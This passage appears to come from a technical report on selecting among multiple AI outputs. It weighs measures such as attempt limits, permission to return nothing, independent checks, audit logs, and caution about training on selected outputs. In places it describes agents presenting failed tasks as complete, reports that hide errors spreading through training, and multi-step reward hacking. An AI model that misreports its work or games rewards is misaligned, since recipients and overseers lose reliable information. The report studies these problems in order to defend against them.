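Soft selection helped less in the robot experiment. With 75 candidates, the best soft setting raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent when the verifier underestimated how strongly the arm would respond, from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent when it overestimated the response, and from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent when it misjudged the positions of objects. These gains are probably slightly too high, because Khattar and colleagues chose the best of four settings on the same tasks they used to measure the gains. No single setting was best in every case.

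### Permission to return nothing

A limit on attempts helps only if the pipeline can stop without delivering an answer. With three attempts, the pipeline in the example finds no acceptable answer for 427 of the 1,000 tasks. If it had to deliver the last rejected candidate for each of those tasks, about 424 of those answers would be wrong, and the share of all delivered answers that were wrong would rise from 13 to 50 per cent.

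*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a final check that could withhold a result but couldn't trigger another attempt. Six models handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop, such as returns or order changes. After each conversation, the model that had handled it read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and judged whether the task was complete. It had no access to the shop's database, which the researchers used to determine what had really happened.

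| Outcome of the work | Episodes | Rejected by the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 137 | 83 (61%) |
| Succeeded | 92 | 16 (17%) |

The check reduced wrongly accepted episodes from 57 to 21 per cent of all episodes and cost less than one cent per episode, but it also withheld 17 per cent of the correct episodes. This is a surprisingly good result for a model checking its own work from fragments of a conversation. About 39 per cent of the episodes that passed were still failures, compared with about 59 per cent before the check.

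Stopping after a rejection was essential to this result. The check passed about 37 per cent of the failures that the agent had presented as complete. If the agent kept failing in the same way and each attempt was checked independently, at least one of five failures would pass about 90 per cent of the time.

The check stopped 83 failures and withheld 16 successes, so the trade is worthwhile if accepting a failure does at least a fifth as much harm as a success does good, ignoring the small cost of running the check. The paper's own calculation favours the check more because it counts correct work in full even when the check withheld it. In a small pilot with airline requests, the check again rejected 61 per cent of failures but withheld seven of 17 successes.

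The agent may already have issued a refund or made a cancellation by the time of the final check, and withholding its report doesn't undo that. So a pipeline that takes such actions also needs a check before them.

To avoid reporting true but unrepresentative results, the pipeline must treat an inconclusive finding as a result. If the checkout filter had kept analyses that ended with "the data do not settle it", the ranker would have received eighteen of them. The ranker would also have needed a different criterion, because ranking by clarity would still have excluded all eighteen.

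### What the recipient is told

Attaching the attempt count to each answer gives recipients much of the benefit of a limit on attempts and lets them choose the limit themselves. In the example with up to fifty attempts, 496 of the answers that passed within three attempts were right and 77 were wrong. Of those that passed later, 70 were right and 332 were wrong. A cautious recipient could use only the first group, while one who can check answers easily might search the second for the 70 right ones.

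The number of calls also provides much of the information missing from the checkout report, but it leaves out any searching within a call. A call that tries thirty customer groups and reports the best would count as one attempt. To include those searches, the pipeline would have to count analyses, which requires a record of what each call ran.

Luo and colleagues tested whether such records help an auditor. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects by automated research systems. Half of the projects had the flaw, so guessing would be right half the time. A language model then looked for the flaw, using either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

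| Flaw | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% |

The last of the four flaws is closest to this report's subject. When the auditor had only the paper, it caught 32 per cent of cases with this flaw and did little better than chance, as one would expect if each paper looked sound by itself. Adding the logs and code raised this to 67 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms.

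The auditor is not yet accurate enough to decide on its own. Across all four flaws, it flagged 30 per cent of sound projects as flawed. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22 per cent of the projects it flagged would actually be flawed. It also had instructions for finding the specific flaw. The researchers had planted some of the flaws, including the misused test data, and edited the logs to match, so flaws that occur naturally may be harder to detect.

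Records are useful only if they are complete. Bhardwaj and colleagues store each verdict in a ledger whose entries are mathematically linked, so outsiders can detect later changes. If the ledger includes rejections, it also shows how many attempts were made, and that count is hard to alter unnoticed. Without such a record, outsiders can use the m-value to estimate how unusual a result is.

Voluntary disclosure may put an honest supplier at a disadvantage. A report headed "best of twenty analyses" looks weaker than an identical report with no heading, even if the pipeline that produced the second report also ran twenty. Buyers could avoid this by requiring every supplier to state how many analyses it ran. None of the experiments discussed here tested whether managers or other recipients would interpret that number correctly.

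### Training on selected outputs

Training a model on selected outputs passes the evaluator's errors on to it. In the example with fifty attempts, 42 per cent of the accepted answers would teach the model something wrong, compared with 13 per cent with a limit of three attempts and 7 per cent with two independent checks. Attempt counts are useful here too, because a developer could drop or recheck the answers that took the most attempts.

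Softer selection slows the spread of reports that hide errors. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of a model's reports hid an error, and training on the best of four raised that share to 92 per cent in four rounds. Training on a random choice from the top half would only double the share each round, reaching 16 per cent after four rounds and 64 per cent after six. Softer selection therefore gives developers more time to notice the problem but doesn't solve it.

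The safest choice is not to train on selected outputs, but this gives up a common way to improve a model. A compromise is to train on outputs chosen by one evaluator and test single calls with another that had no part in the choice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a different precaution for agents that work in several steps. Developers reward each step according to an overseer's approval at the time and don't use later outcomes to adjust the model. Training is then less likely to reinforce an early step whose only purpose is to make cheating possible later. According to that paper, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) showed that this can prevent reward hacking over several steps. The precaution wouldn't remove a bias in the overseer's approval.

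### Matching the measure to the problem

A second check may catch badly joined data, but it will pass a correct analysis that happens to have the most favorable result of twenty. The table compares the measures by the kind of problem they address.

| Measure | Wrong results | True but unrepresentative results | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding results or test scores from the selector | Helps if errors produce striking results | Helps | Whether the scores affect selection, but not the remedy |
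| Second, independent check | Helps | Little effect if it sees only the chosen result | Accuracy and shared errors |
| Limit on attempts | Helps if tasks differ in difficulty | Helps, because fewer results compete | Wrong programs, unsafe robot movements |
| Softer selection | Helps if the highest scores are the least reliable | Reduces the effect | Accuracy, quality scores, game scores, robot safety |
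| Permission to return nothing | Helps | Helps if "inconclusive" counts as a result | Wrongly accepted customer-service tasks |
| Logs and code for an auditor | Helps | Helps | Detection of flawed research, including selective reporting |
| Attempt count for the recipient | Warns of lower reliability | Helps if the recipient allows for it | Theory, but no trial with recipients of pipeline reports |
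| No training on selected outputs | Stops the habit spreading to the model | Same | No direct comparison of pipelines with and without it |

Only the log audit tested a remedy against selective reporting itself, and it used a language model as the reader. The argument that the other measures help prevent misleading results is based on the arithmetic of selection or on experiments that counted errors.

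The measures can also work against each other. A second check that demands a clear conclusion may remove honest inconclusive analyses along with wrong ones. In the checkout pipeline, a better combination would be a check that looks for faults in the method without seeing the result, followed by a last call that receives every analysis that passed. That call could report how many found a rise, how many found a fall and how many found nothing.
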